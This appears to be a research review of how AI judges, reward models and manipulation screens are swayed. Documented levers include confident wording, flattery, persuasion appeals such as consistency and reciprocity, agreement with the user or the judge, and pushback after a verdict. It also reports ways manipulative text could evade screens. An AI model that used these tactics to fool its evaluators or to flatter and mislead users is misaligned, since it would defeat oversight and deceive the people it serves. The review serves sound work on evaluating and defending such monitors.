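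Newer reward models have the same problem. Fein and colleagues tested five, including Skywork-Llama-8B, the leader on a public ranking, with four sets of questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When they added a short statement of doubt to the correct answer, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the plain wrong answer scored higher than the hedged correct one more than half the time. On grade-school math problems, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer higher only 26.5% of the time.

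Confident wording outweighed correctness here, which almost never happened with GPT-4o-mini. The reward models had at most about 8 billion parameters and had to judge the answers from what they had learned in training, so a small g partly explains this, but it can't be the whole explanation. The oldest and weakest of the five models lost only 9.4 points, while a much more accurate Skywork model lost 23.1. The size of the tone bonus therefore also differs between models, and a more accurate model doesn't necessarily have a smaller one.

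This preference would be justified if reward models rewarded confidence mainly on questions where they could recognize the right answer. Fein and colleagues tested this by appending a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measuring the correlation between the label each model rewarded most and correctness. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and essentially zero for the worst, so some reward models do only slightly more than reward confidence everywhere.

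The preference may have come from people. In the human preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined, raters did not favor confidence markers, but they did disfavor hedged responses. EMBER's annotators showed almost no such dislike, but they were checking answers against a reference, whereas raters who produce preference data pick the response they like better. A reward model trained on those preferences would learn to penalize hedging even if the same raters would have accepted the hedged answer when asked only about correctness.

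## Flattery, warmth and agreement

Judges may also learn from human preferences to reward responses that please the reader. Researchers usually call this flattery or sycophancy, but those words cover at least four things. Suppose a user writes that homework is useless and asks what the research shows. A response could compliment the judge grading it, be warm toward the user, tell the user they are right, or reach the conclusion the judge would have reached itself.

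A manipulation screen should treat flattery, warmth and agreement differently. A normal response has no reason to address a judge, so a compliment to the judge is good evidence that the writer is trying to influence the verdict. Warmth toward the user is often good manners, and agreeing with the user is fine when the user is right. Agreement with the judge's view is the hardest to notice because nothing in the wording reveals it.

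### Praise addressed to the judge

Hwang and colleagues ran the main test of praise. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions containing deliberate errors, which human annotators checked. Fourteen AI judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without a short added appeal. There were seven kinds of appeal. The paper's main results cover four of the judges (two Qwen models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o), which gives 24 combinations of judge and benchmark for each kind of appeal. The last column of the table is calculated from those results and includes the cases where scores fell.

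| Appeal | What it does | Cases where scores rose (of 24) | Mean rise in those cases | Mean change in all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claims the judge approved similar work before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Asks the judge to repay the writer's effort | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Ties approval to the judge's role or values | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | Claims an expert's approval | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
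| Flattery | Compliments the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Stresses the writer's hardship | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

Flattery raised scores in two-thirds of cases, but its average effect was only about a hundredth of a point on the five-point scale. Praise may be more effective than this suggests, because the identity appeal also compliments the judge, for valuing logic and accuracy, and it raised scores more. Flattery also had a larger effect when combined with another appeal. For the smaller Qwen judge, flattery alone raised scores by an average of 1.1% and the consistency appeal alone by about 2.4%, while the two together raised them by 5.5%.

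Some appeals backfired. GPT-4o gave lower scores on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%, when a solution claimed majority support. But it gave higher scores on five of the six when a solution appealed to reciprocity, so it didn't treat every obvious tactic as a warning sign.

Hwang and colleagues also tried pairwise judging, using the smaller Qwen model and 100 questions from one benchmark. Each question had two solutions, A and B. With no appeals, A won 36% of comparisons, B won 41% and 23% were ties. When they added an appeal to A only, A's share rose for every kind of appeal except pity, reaching 42% with the consistency appeal.

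A did overtake B in total wins, which Hwang and colleagues read as evidence that persuasion can reverse a ranking. But B's share barely fell, from 41% to 40.5% with the consistency appeal, while ties fell from 23% to 17.5%. The appeals may mostly have turned ties into wins, much as assertive wording did for GPT-4o-mini. The totals aren't enough to confirm this, because changes in opposite directions may have canceled out.

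Instructing the judge to ignore persuasion only partly helped. It reduced the smaller Qwen model's response to some appeals, including consistency, but not to identity or reciprocity. Step-by-step reasoning tended to backfire because the judge often used the persuasive language to justify its score.

Every solution in the main test was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether praise makes a judge worse at telling good work from bad or just raises all its scores. The results also give little basis for predicting how current judges would do, because the newest judge tested, GPT-4.1 mini, dates from April 2025, and larger models did not clearly do better than smaller ones.

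### Agreement with the user

Research on agreement began with assistants rather than judges. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces it to work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeat a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues followed in 2023 with a study of whether five assistants matched users' views, gave way to them on factual matters and copied their mistakes.

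Later papers draw on Sharma and colleagues to explain how preference models can contribute to sycophancy. If people favor responses that accept their premises, a preference model trained on their choices can learn to reward agreement itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) starts from this explanation and examines when the bias arises.

Fein and colleagues have since tested this directly on five reward models. The user asks a question and suggests an answer, and the reward model scores one response that accepts the suggestion and another that gives a different answer. Reward models that had preferred the right answer switched to the user's wrong one between 11.7% and 86.9% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. Skywork-Llama-8B had the lowest rate, on one set of general questions, but switched 51% of the time on grade-school math problems.

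A user's guess, like a confident tone, can be real evidence, so it might be reasonable for a scorer to move somewhat toward it. This defense seems weak for grade-school math, where the scorer had already ranked the right answer first and the user showed no working. However, these reward models don't reason in writing before they score, so they may have been less sure than their rankings suggest.

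Opinions are different because there may be no right answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) generated 100 questions in which the user expresses an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model rewrote a response to each question to agree more with the user, then rewrote that version to remove the added agreement. The final pair consisted of these two rewrites, so that both shared any side effects of rewriting.

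People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, while three models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. With 100 pairs, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Four reward models were close to the human rate.

The reward models were trained on preference data but didn't favor agreement as strongly as the prompted judges did, which fits a little awkwardly with the explanation based on preference data. One possibility is that the prompted judges acquired this preference from other parts of their training, such as learning to be pleasant assistants. Another is that the two kinds of scorer respond to different features of the rewritten text, since the rewrites did more than agree. The researchers' example also calls the user's question insightful, so the result mixes agreement with compliments.

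*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tests a larger set of 18 judges on 295 pairs of responses that people had ranked. A language model rewrote the worse response to flatter or agree with the user and removed such wording from the better one. A second model then discarded pairs whose order no longer seemed right. Of the pairs each judge had originally ranked correctly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet now got 8.1% wrong, o4-mini 14.8% and GPT-3.5-turbo 39.7%. Auto-J-13B, a model fine-tuned for judging, did worst at 50.3%.

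The lower figures probably overstate the bias, because they count only changes for the worse. Across all 12 kinds of bias in the benchmark, rewriting turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts into errors but also corrected 291 of its errors. Its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, so much of its apparent susceptibility may have been noise. GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker judge, had a large bias. Rewriting turned 1,087 of its correct verdicts into errors and corrected only 118 errors, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

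### Warmth without agreement

There is little evidence on whether warmth alone sways AI judges. To test this cleanly, researchers would need to make a response kinder without changing its content or position, check with people that it was no better or worse as an answer, and see whether AI judges preferred it. No such test seems to exist yet, or at least none is well known.

The nearest substitute for a test of warmth is the test of emotional tone in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, which made the worse response in each pair more emotional, for example by expressing excitement about a wrong answer. The share of correct verdicts that became wrong ranged from 3.0% for Kimi-K2 to 51.4% for Prometheus-7B, another model fine-tuned for judging. In 16 of the 18 judges, emotional tone did less damage than flattery and agreement. CALM, an earlier catalogue of judge biases, also tests emotional tone,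 and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applies that catalogue to newer judges. But a judge could easily reward excitement about a fact and ignore kindness toward the person asking, or the reverse.

Warmth is hard to isolate, partly because warmer responses tend to differ in content too. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent evaluations of personal conflicts and unpopular opinions with what the models then told the user. When answering the user, the models tended to soften or withhold negative judgments, and moved toward agreement or took no stance. A kinder response from such a model will often be less candid too, so a judge that prefers it could be responding to either the kindness or the lack of candor.

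This is a serious gap for a manipulation screen, which has to accept ordinary kindness but flag kindness used to lower someone's guard. Without a measurement of warmth's effect, an operator can't tell whether a friendly manner makes a screen too lenient or too suspicious.

### Agreement with the judge's own view

A response can also score well because it matches what the judging model already treats as true. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models rate arguments from 1 to 7 for persuasiveness. Their dataset, ConvinceQA, contains 27,756 arguments for and against claims that are subjective, harmful or false.

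The simplest comparison uses single-sentence claims without reasons. In one example, a model gave a 1 to the claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 and a 6 to the claim that it cannot. Human raters gave both a 1 because neither contains an argument. Across all the harmful claims, the denial scored higher by 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B, 1.57 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. The largest gap, about 3.4 points, occurred when a version of the open-weight model Tulu-3 rated misinformation.

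The researchers tried four prompts, one of which told the judge to rate the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None reduced the bias for harmful claims or misinformation, and an instruction to set agreement aside made it worse in 35% to 43% of conditions. The judges' written reasoning helps explain why. In 88% of the failures, the judge noted that the sentence offered no evidence but still gave it a high score, often because it considered the claim generally accepted.

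True claims may really be more persuasive, at least to an informed reader, in which case a judge that rates them higher is answering the question correctly. To test this, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person and trained a small model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising him. Its ratings of bare praise for him rose by about 1.2 points on average, and its ratings of strong arguments against him fell by about 1.1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. A few individual ratings moved by 5 or 6 points.

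This shows that a learned belief can change a rating, whether or not the belief is accurate. It doesn't fully answer the objection, since a judge that had learned a false claim as true would also rate it as more persuasive. The judges were instructed to rate only the rhetoric, and people gave the same sentences equally low scores, which is a better answer.

The bias also appeared in more realistic tasks, though its size varied a lot. GPT-4o-mini scored well-written essays with a harmful conclusion 2.76 points lower than structurally identical essays with the opposite conclusion. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was only 0.24 points. In debates where both sides used the same speech structure, GPT-4o-mini scored the true side about 2 points higher. An operator may want a judge to favor the true side of a debate, so the essay results are stronger evidence of a fault.

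Judges can also fail when they have a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes judges misgrading answers to questions because of their own knowledge, and common changes to the prompt didn't fix this. Giving a judge the right answer may therefore protect it less when that answer conflicts with what the model learned in training.

Preference training may make the bias worse. Zahraei and colleagues compared versions of Tulu-3 saved at successive stages of its training. On misinformation, the gap was 2.44 points after training on example responses, 3.29 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and 3.14 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The researchers blame the training data rather than the training method.

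None of these judges was screening for manipulation, but the same bias could affect one that was. It might accept a one-sided response as plain information because the response argued for something the judge already treated as true, and flag an honest case for an unusual conclusion as an attempt to mislead. A response could match the judge's view without the writing model trying to please it, if both models had learned the same mistake. The shared errors measured by Kim, Garg and colleagues suggest that this often happens. Most of the models tested were small, however, so the results don't establish how large the effect is in today's strongest judges.

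### Pressure after a verdict

In all of these experiments, the judge read a response and gave a verdict, with no further discussion. A judge that can hold a conversation may also change its verdict when someone challenges it, as in *Stability vs. Manipulability*.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, tests whether AI judges change their verdicts when challenged. It covers nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 14 tasks involving safety, toxicity, detection of AI-written text, and hedging or refusal in answers about politics. Half the tasks had two possible verdicts and half used a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers challenged each verdict over ten turns. Some challenges followed a script that expressed mild doubt, gave a counterargument, or claimed that an expert or several reviewers disagreed. In other conversations, another model wrote each challenge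 after reading the exchange so far. A verdict counted as changed if it switched to the opposite one on a two-verdict task or, usually, if it moved by at least two points on a rating task.

According to the paper's summary, judges changed their verdicts 25% to 71% of the time under scripted pushback and 62% to 91% of the time against the adaptive persuader. These ranges seem to be across tasks, with each task's rate averaged over the nine judges. The judges also differed widely. Across all tasks and kinds of pressure, GPT-5 kept its verdict 42% of the time on average, and Grok-4.1 Reasoning 81%.

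The range for the adaptive persuader is also higher than the share of judgments that had changed by the end of a conversation. At the tenth turn, 54.5% of two-way verdicts and 44.5% of ratings differed from the original. The range is probably higher because it counts an item as changed if any of three persuaders changed the judgment, or if the judgment changed at any turn. By either measure, the persuader often changed the judges' decisions.

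The researchers deliberately chose difficult items, which makes scripted pushback look more effective than it would normally be. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, the rates of change under scripted pushback were 5 to 13 percentage points lower. Under the adaptive persuader, the rates were almost the same (70.3% on the ordinary sample and 69.7% on the difficult one).

Where correct labels were available, 56% to 63% of verdict changes under scripted pressure moved away from them, as did 70% against the adaptive persuader. A judge that starts out right on 60% of two-way items and then changes verdicts at random will make 60% of its changes in the wrong direction. The scripted results are therefore consistent with judges changing verdicts more or less regardless of the truth. Such changes still reduce accuracy, whereas a second look should ideally fix more mistakes than it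 creates.

The nine judges changed their judgments most on items where they had disagreed with one another before being challenged. The correlation between initial agreement and later change averaged about −0.59. This fits the earlier account of confident wording, in which a cue matters most when a judge sees little difference between the options.

Models from the same developer may also share weaknesses. All three persuader models were better at persuading other models from their own developer than models from elsewhere. Claude 4.6 Opus, for example, changed 62% of verdicts by other models from its developer and 47% of verdicts by the rest. But the comparison depends heavily on which models were in each group, and Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed only 19% of verdicts when it argued against itself.

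### Why a rebuttal does more than a comparison

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, separated the effect of an argument from the effect of the conversation around it. They collected multiple-choice questions on which models disagreed and used one model's answer and reasoning to challenge another's answer. In the first setting, a user presented the challenge as a rebuttal to the model's earlier answer. In the second, the model saw the same two answers together and had to choose the more accurate one.

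The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model abandoned a correct answer for the challenger's wrong one.

| Model | User's rebuttal | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5 | 22.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 49.6 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.8 | 35.7 |

Seven of the eight models gave way more often to the rebuttal. GPT-4o-mini was the exception, for reasons that are unclear.

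The experiment doesn't fully explain this gap, but some of its other results suggest that models defer to the user. When a user confidently asserted, in casual language and without giving reasons, that the answer should be something else, models switched 84.5% of the time and gave up 75.7% of their correct answers. They switched 56.1% of the time after a formal message containing a full argument, and 24.1% after one containing only the rival answer. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because only the formal messages included an instruction to take the model's earlier analysis into account.

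The two settings also give the model different tasks. In a conversation, it replies to someone who has just objected, and its training has probably rewarded it for pleasing such people. In a side-by-side comparison, it only picks the better answer, and neither answer belongs to the person asking. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* reports that models give softer judgments when they answer users directly, which fits this explanation. Order could also contribute, since a rebuttal always comes after the original answer. Kim and Khashabi didn't test these possibilities separately.

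The quality of the arguments had some effect. Kim and Khashabi found that models switched more often when their original answer was wrong than when it was right. The gap was 24.6 percentage points when models judged the answers side by side, 21.1 after a fully argued rebuttal and 17.1 after a bare assertion. Models switched less often when judging side by side than after the full rebuttal, and their switches were better targeted at wrong answers.

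A screen that gives a single verdict is less exposed to this kind of pressure because it reads text written for a user, and nobody can argue with its decision. For such a screen, the more relevant result from *Jagged Judges* is that verdicts changed only 2% to 9% of the time when the researchers repeated a question or altered it trivially, without pushback. The response itself can still persuade the screen. Even in a side-by-side comparison, GPT-4.1 nano abandoned 56.1% of its correct answers.

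A response can put some of the pressure of a conversation on a judge that reads it only once. The consistency appeal, the most effective one in the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, refers to earlier verdicts that a one-shot judge can't check because it has no record of them.

The protection also depends on the verdict being final. If a moderation system lets authors appeal to the same judge, as the Meta researchers imagine, the judge faces the kind of pushback that changed many verdicts in their experiments. Kim and Khashabi's results suggest giving a fresh judge the original verdict and the objection side by side. Authors who can revise and resubmit a rejected response can also learn from each verdict without arguing with the judge.

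## Whether a judge told to look for manipulation is moved too

Most experiments on whether AI judges can be swayed ask the judge how good or how correct a response is. The results don't show how a judge behaves when told to look for manipulation because, as skeptics argue, that instruction can reverse the effect of a cue such as flattery.

Whether a cue makes the judge more or less suspicious should depend on what the judge takes the cue to mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flattery appears in 60% of manipulative responses and 20% of honest ones, while a calm expert manner appears in 30% of manipulative responses and 50% of honest ones. Flattery should then triple the odds that a response is manipulative, and an expert manner should cut them by 40%. A judge that had learned these frequencies would flag flattering responses more often and expert-sounding ones less often, and it would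 be right on average until manipulative writers learned to sound like experts.

A screen for manipulation could catch one tactic reliably and miss another, and a single accuracy figure would hide this. The most direct evidence comes from Eshuijs and colleagues, who asked judges to rate manipulation and reported results for different tactics.

### A judge with an honest answer to compare

Their method is JUSSA, short for Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives. It works as follows:

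1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes 40 ordinary questions for each manipulative tactic, such as which supplements help with insomnia.
2. Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open-weight model, answers each question twice. One prompt contains only the question, and the other adds an instruction to use the tactic subtly.
3. The researchers compute a steering vector, a set of numbers that changes a model's behavior when they add it to the model's internal activations. They need only one training example for this.
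4. Gemma answers again with the vector added. The result is the honest alternative.
5. The judge sees the question (without the manipulative instruction), the original response and the alternative. It scores both from 0 to 10 for correctness and for manipulation, but only the original's manipulation score counts.

In step 3, the researchers look for the vector v that minimizes

−Σ log P(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁, x, v)

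where y is the honest answer in the training example, k runs over its tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time), and x is the prompt with the manipulative instruction. In other words, v makes the honest answer as likely as possible even when the model has an instruction to manipulate. Every original response gets its own alternative, whether it is honest or manipulative, so the presence of an alternative can't reveal which kind the judge is reading.

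The researchers began with 13 tactics and kept nine:

| Type | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | False credentials, manufactured consensus, hidden premises | False causality, risk distortion |
| Skewed presentation | Cherry-picked evidence, strategic omission, promoting AI assistants | False dichotomy, false transparency |
| Emotional pressure | Emotional manipulation, artificial time pressure, manufactured scarcity | None |

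The researchers dropped four tactics because GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent results even when it saw the honest and manipulative answers together. They found that some of Gemma's ordinary answers already used these tactics, and that some of the manipulation was too subtle to detect. For the nine remaining tactics, GPT-4.1 preferred the honest answer 98.9% of the time when it saw both.

This is a sensible way to get clean data for testing a method, but it probably makes screens look better than they would in practice. For example, the headline results leave out false transparency, the tactic of admitting a few drawbacks to look balanced while still steering the reader. It may resemble good writing more than any other tactic on the list.

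Three human annotators also checked the data by ranking three responses to each question: the ordinary answer, the manipulative one, and the steered version of the manipulative one. On the 90 questions they saw from the nine kept categories, they rated the manipulative response as more manipulative than the ordinary one in 92.2% of cases and than the steered one in 88.9%.

The annotators disagreed more than those percentages suggest. They ranked the manipulative response above the ordinary one in only 77% of individual ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.23 for the full rankings. Eshuijs and colleagues also simulated raters who had the same general tendency but no insight into particular questions, and they produced about the same majority-vote rate. So the annotators confirmed that the manipulative responses were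 worse as a group, but their ratings gave little evidence about any particular pair.

With no alternative to compare, GPT-4.1 had an average AUROC of 0.893 across the nine categories, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had 0.859. With the alternative, these rose to 0.946 and 0.929. Both judges could therefore detect a good deal of manipulation without the alternative, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to screen for it.

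Pooling all the categories lowers the figures to 0.846 for GPT-4.1 alone and 0.911 with the alternative. Presumably some tactics attract higher scores than others, so a score that is suspicious for one tactic is normal for another. The pooled figures are more realistic because a working screen usually applies one threshold to every input.

### Flattery and false credentials

Both judges initially struggled with false credentials. For this category, Gemma was instructed to imply expertise through technical vocabulary and an authoritative manner, without claiming a qualification. Its answers also tended to mention unidentified studies. False credentials were difficult again when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the responses, so the problem isn't specific to Gemma.

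Strong judges had much less trouble with flattery, which Eshuijs and colleagues tested on a separate set of 300 poems. Gemma commented on each poem twice, once when asked to be objective and once after the user said they really liked the poem. GPT-4.1 separated the two kinds of comment with an AUROC of 0.957, even without an alternative for comparison.

The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge, working alone, failed to score the manipulative or flattering response as worse. Ties appear to count as failures.

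| Judge | Nine manipulative tactics (360 pairs) | Flattery about poems (300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 36% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22% | 12% |

The three stronger judges failed on manipulation about two to four times as often as on flattery. GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest judge, failed more often on flattery and got most of those pairs wrong. As judges improve, they may therefore learn to catch flattery before they learn to resist an expert manner.

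This is roughly what the shared-weakness view predicts for an obvious tactic and for one that resembles good writing. It also fits Yin and colleagues' finding that invented citations and jargon misled quality judges far more than a confident tone did.

However, the two tests aren't directly comparable. In the flattery test, judges scored sycophancy, which their instruction defined as "excessive agreement or flattery regardless of merit". In the manipulation test, they scored only how manipulative the response was, and their instruction didn't name any tactic. GPT-4.1 might have caught more false credentials if its instruction had mentioned them, and it might have missed more flattery under the general instruction. The two tests also used different kinds of text, and praise for a four-line poem is fairly easy to spot.

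Flattery can be much subtler than open praise. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, studied responses that protect a user's self-image when criticism is due, for example by softening the criticism or accepting the user's account of a quarrel. They point out that two existing sycophancy benchmarks, one for factual agreement and the other for this social kind, ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. So a high score for detecting open praise is weak evidence that a screen can detect a tactful failure to criticize.

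A more serious problem for the central question is that the manipulative responses were also worse answers. People gave them an average of 2.57 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.63 for the ordinary ones, and GPT-4.1's ratings showed a similar gap. A judge could have caught some of the manipulative responses just by marking down poor answers. A manipulative response as accurate and well written as an honest one would probably be harder to catch.

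### What the alternative changes

The benefit of the alternative came almost entirely from pairs that a judge had got wrong on its own. GPT-4.1's AUROC rose from 0.485 to 0.815 on the 65 manipulation pairs it had failed, but only from 0.930 to 0.945 on the other 295. Some of the first increase is regression to the mean, since a judge will tend to do better on any second attempt at pairs chosen because it got them wrong, but regression to the mean can't explain the average improvement across all pairs.

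In one example, a comparison helped the judge detect manipulation. A user asked whether a "growth mindset" is the key factor in professional success, and the manipulative answer cited a survey by an invented institute and claimed near-unanimous expert support. When GPT-4.1 nano rated each answer alone, it gave the manipulative one only 2 out of 10 for manipulation and the ordinary one 1. When it was also given a more careful alternative, the scores rose to 7 and 2. Apparently the judge had treated the invented survey as information until it had an answer without one for comparison.

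GPT-4.1 nano's pooled AUROC for manipulation, though, fell from 0.813 to 0.730 with the alternative, mostly because it began to misjudge pairs it had previously ranked correctly. The pattern reversed on flattery, where the alternative raised nano's AUROC from 0.709 to 0.848 but lowered GPT-4.1's from 0.957 to 0.907, perhaps because GPT-4.1 had so little room to improve. An operator would have to test each combination of judge and tactic before relying on the method.

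The content of the alternative matters. When it was a second ordinary sample from the same model, GPT-4.1's AUROC for manipulation fell to 0.778, well below the 0.846 it achieved with no alternative. Asking Gemma to be objective and honest produced an alternative that raised the AUROC to 0.876, compared with 0.911 for steering. The request for honesty therefore helped, but less than half as much as steering did.

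It is less clear that the judge was comparing honesty. Steering made Gemma much more likely to state that it was an AI, which none of the manipulative responses did. Seeing the steered response may have taught the judge to suspect answers without such a disclaimer, but a disclaimer is a surface cue that a manipulative writer could add. Eshuijs and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate honesty from the style that comes with it.

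A judge shown the alternative was also told that it was "more honest" and asked which response gave more honest guidance. The prompt for a judge working alone included neither that description nor that question. This extra emphasis on honesty could explain some of the improvement, although it applied equally to honest and manipulative originals.

### How other screens compare with human labels

Developers of other screens have mostly validated them by checking how well they agree with people. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for six "dark patterns", a software design term for features that manipulate users against their own intentions. These include sycophancy, brand bias (favoring the developer's own products) and attempts to seem like the user's friend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o judged the responses, and three people labeled 1,680 of them.

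Overall agreement looked good, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.70 and 0.75 for the three judges. Like alpha, kappa is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. But agreement varied by category, with kappas of at least 0.90 for harmful content, the easiest category, and 0.44 to 0.49 for brand bias. The Gemini judge was also more lenient than the other two toward brand bias in Gemini models, a blind spot that might be expected in a screen from the same developer.

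For sycophancy, all three judges gave the same label as people at least 89% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because people labeled only about 8% of the responses sycophantic. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with them about 92% of the time. The published agreement figures are detailed enough to estimate what each judge caught and what it flagged wrongly:

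| Judge | Sycophantic responses flagged | Other responses flagged (estimate) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 4% | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | Under 1% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35% | 6% | 0.27 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed most of the sycophancy that people saw, but this seems to be mainly because its threshold for flagging was high. Its d′, which measures how well a judge tells sycophantic responses from others, was at least 2.4, comparable to GPT-4o's 2.9. Its c, which measures reluctance to flag (counting a flag as "yes"), was about 1.4 or higher, compared with 0.3 for GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a d′ of only about 1.1, so lowering its threshold would have produced many more false alarms. These are rough estimates, but they suggest quite different repairs for Claude and Gemini, even though the two missed similar amounts of sycophancy.

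*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, screens for a narrower set of eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging other groups, making users doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The list does not include flattery or false expertise. A response that misled people with false claims of expertise could therefore pass even if the screen caught every instance of the eight cues.

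The screen's 94.8% accuracy was measured on clear examples that outside experts had labeled. The 57.3% came from a challenge set of up to 100 responses per cue, with many borderline cases and no obviously innocent ones, so it isn't an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use.

On the challenge set, people disagreed with about three in ten of the screen's flags (a precision of 69.9%). The share of manipulative responses that it caught is missing, but an upper limit can be calculated from the precision and the 57.3% of all verdicts that were right. The share caught would be highest if every right verdict were a flag. Correct flags would then make up 57.3% of the responses, wrong flags 24.7% (to give a precision of 69.9%), and misses the remaining 18%. The screen would have caught 57.3 out of every 75.3 manipulative responses, or 76%. So by the human labels, it missed at least about a quarter of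 the manipulation in these hard cases, assuming that both figures cover the same responses.

When experts labeled a small part of the challenge set, their agreement with the screen had an alpha of 0.15, compared with −0.046 for the ordinary raters. The DeepMind researchers think this shows that the screen had learned a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople use. They may be right, but 0.15 is still close to chance, so it is safer to conclude that the experts, the ordinary raters and the screen didn't agree much about borderline cases.

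The study also found, across experiments with 10,101 people, that how often a model used manipulative cues didn't consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behavior. This is a reason not to measure harm by counting visible tactics, since a screen could count every appeal to fear correctly and still miss what persuaded people.

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, used GPT-4o to score four-turn conversations between a tested model and a simulated user for 15 manipulative strategies, including flattery and false authority. They define manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with or bypasses a person's rational deliberation. Unlike in an ordinary screen, the judge could also read the tested model's private reasoning, where the model had to write down its strategy. This should make deliberate manipulation much easier to find, even when the response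 is polished.

The judge's instructions also encouraged flagging, telling it to look for as many strategies as possible, count even very subtle signs, and not give a zero lightly. A prompt like this presumably lowers c (again with a flag as "yes") without necessarily improving d′, so the judge catches more manipulation but also wrongly flags ordinary empathy or advice.

Fourteen trained annotators scored 1,680 of the conversations, with two annotators per conversation. They used the scale very differently from the judge and from each other. Most of the judge's total scores fell between 20 and 40 out of 150, while some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120. Yue and colleagues therefore rescaled the judge's scores and each annotator's to have the same average and spread. After rescaling, the correlation between the judge's scores and the annotators' was 0.459.

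This correlation is clearly better than chance, but the judge's scores account for only about 21% of the variation in people's scores (the correlation squared). The rescaling also removes any difference in strictness, so the correlation can't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient. The researchers had used the judge's own scores to choose scenarios with a wide range of manipulation, so the correlation could differ in an ordinary sample.

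Yue and colleagues found that each extra point for false authority went with a drop of 0.126 in the simulated user's resistance, measured from 0 to 1, while each extra point for excessive praise and empathy went with a drop of 0.033. False authority was rarer but seemed to lower resistance more when it appeared.

That could make false authority both the more harmful tactic and the harder one to detect, but the evidence is weak. The comparison uses averages for 65 combinations of model and scenario type, GPT-4o played both the user and the judge, and strategies often appeared together. If the judge also scored false authority too low, each point would represent more of it, and the harm per point would look greater than it is.

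### Why agreement with people can't settle the question

If people and AI judges both see polished responses as less manipulative than they are, comparing their ratings won't reveal the mistake. Their agreement can even make the judges look accurate.

A small model makes this concrete. Let M be how manipulative a response really is and P how polished it is, and suppose that the two are independent and each has a variance of 1. A person gives the response a score of M − bP plus random noise with a variance of 2, where b is the discount for polish. The judge has the same discount and its own independent noise. Then

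correlation between judge and person = (1 + b²) / (3 + b²)

correlation between judge and truth = 1 / √(3 + b²)

When the discount goes from none (b = 0) to large (b = 1), the judge's correlation with the truth falls from 0.58 to 0.50, while its correlation with the person rises from 0.33 to 0.50. The shared bias makes the judge less accurate but improves its validation result.

It is unclear whether people give such a discount when looking for manipulation. They tend to prefer unhedged answers when choosing between responses, but they may read more suspiciously when asked to find manipulation. The danger is greatest when developers fine-tune or select a screen to match human labels, because this rewards the screen for copying any biases in the labels.

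Human disagreement also limits the score that even a perfect judge could get. In the model with b = 0, two people's scores correlate at 0.33, so a judge that measured M exactly would correlate with either of them at only 0.58. In general, if people's errors are independent, the ceiling for comparison with one person is the square root of the correlation between two people. A judge at 0.459 would be nearly perfect if two annotators in *CogManip* typically correlated at 0.25, which would put the ceiling at 0.50, but mediocre if they correlated at 0.64, which would put it at 0.80.

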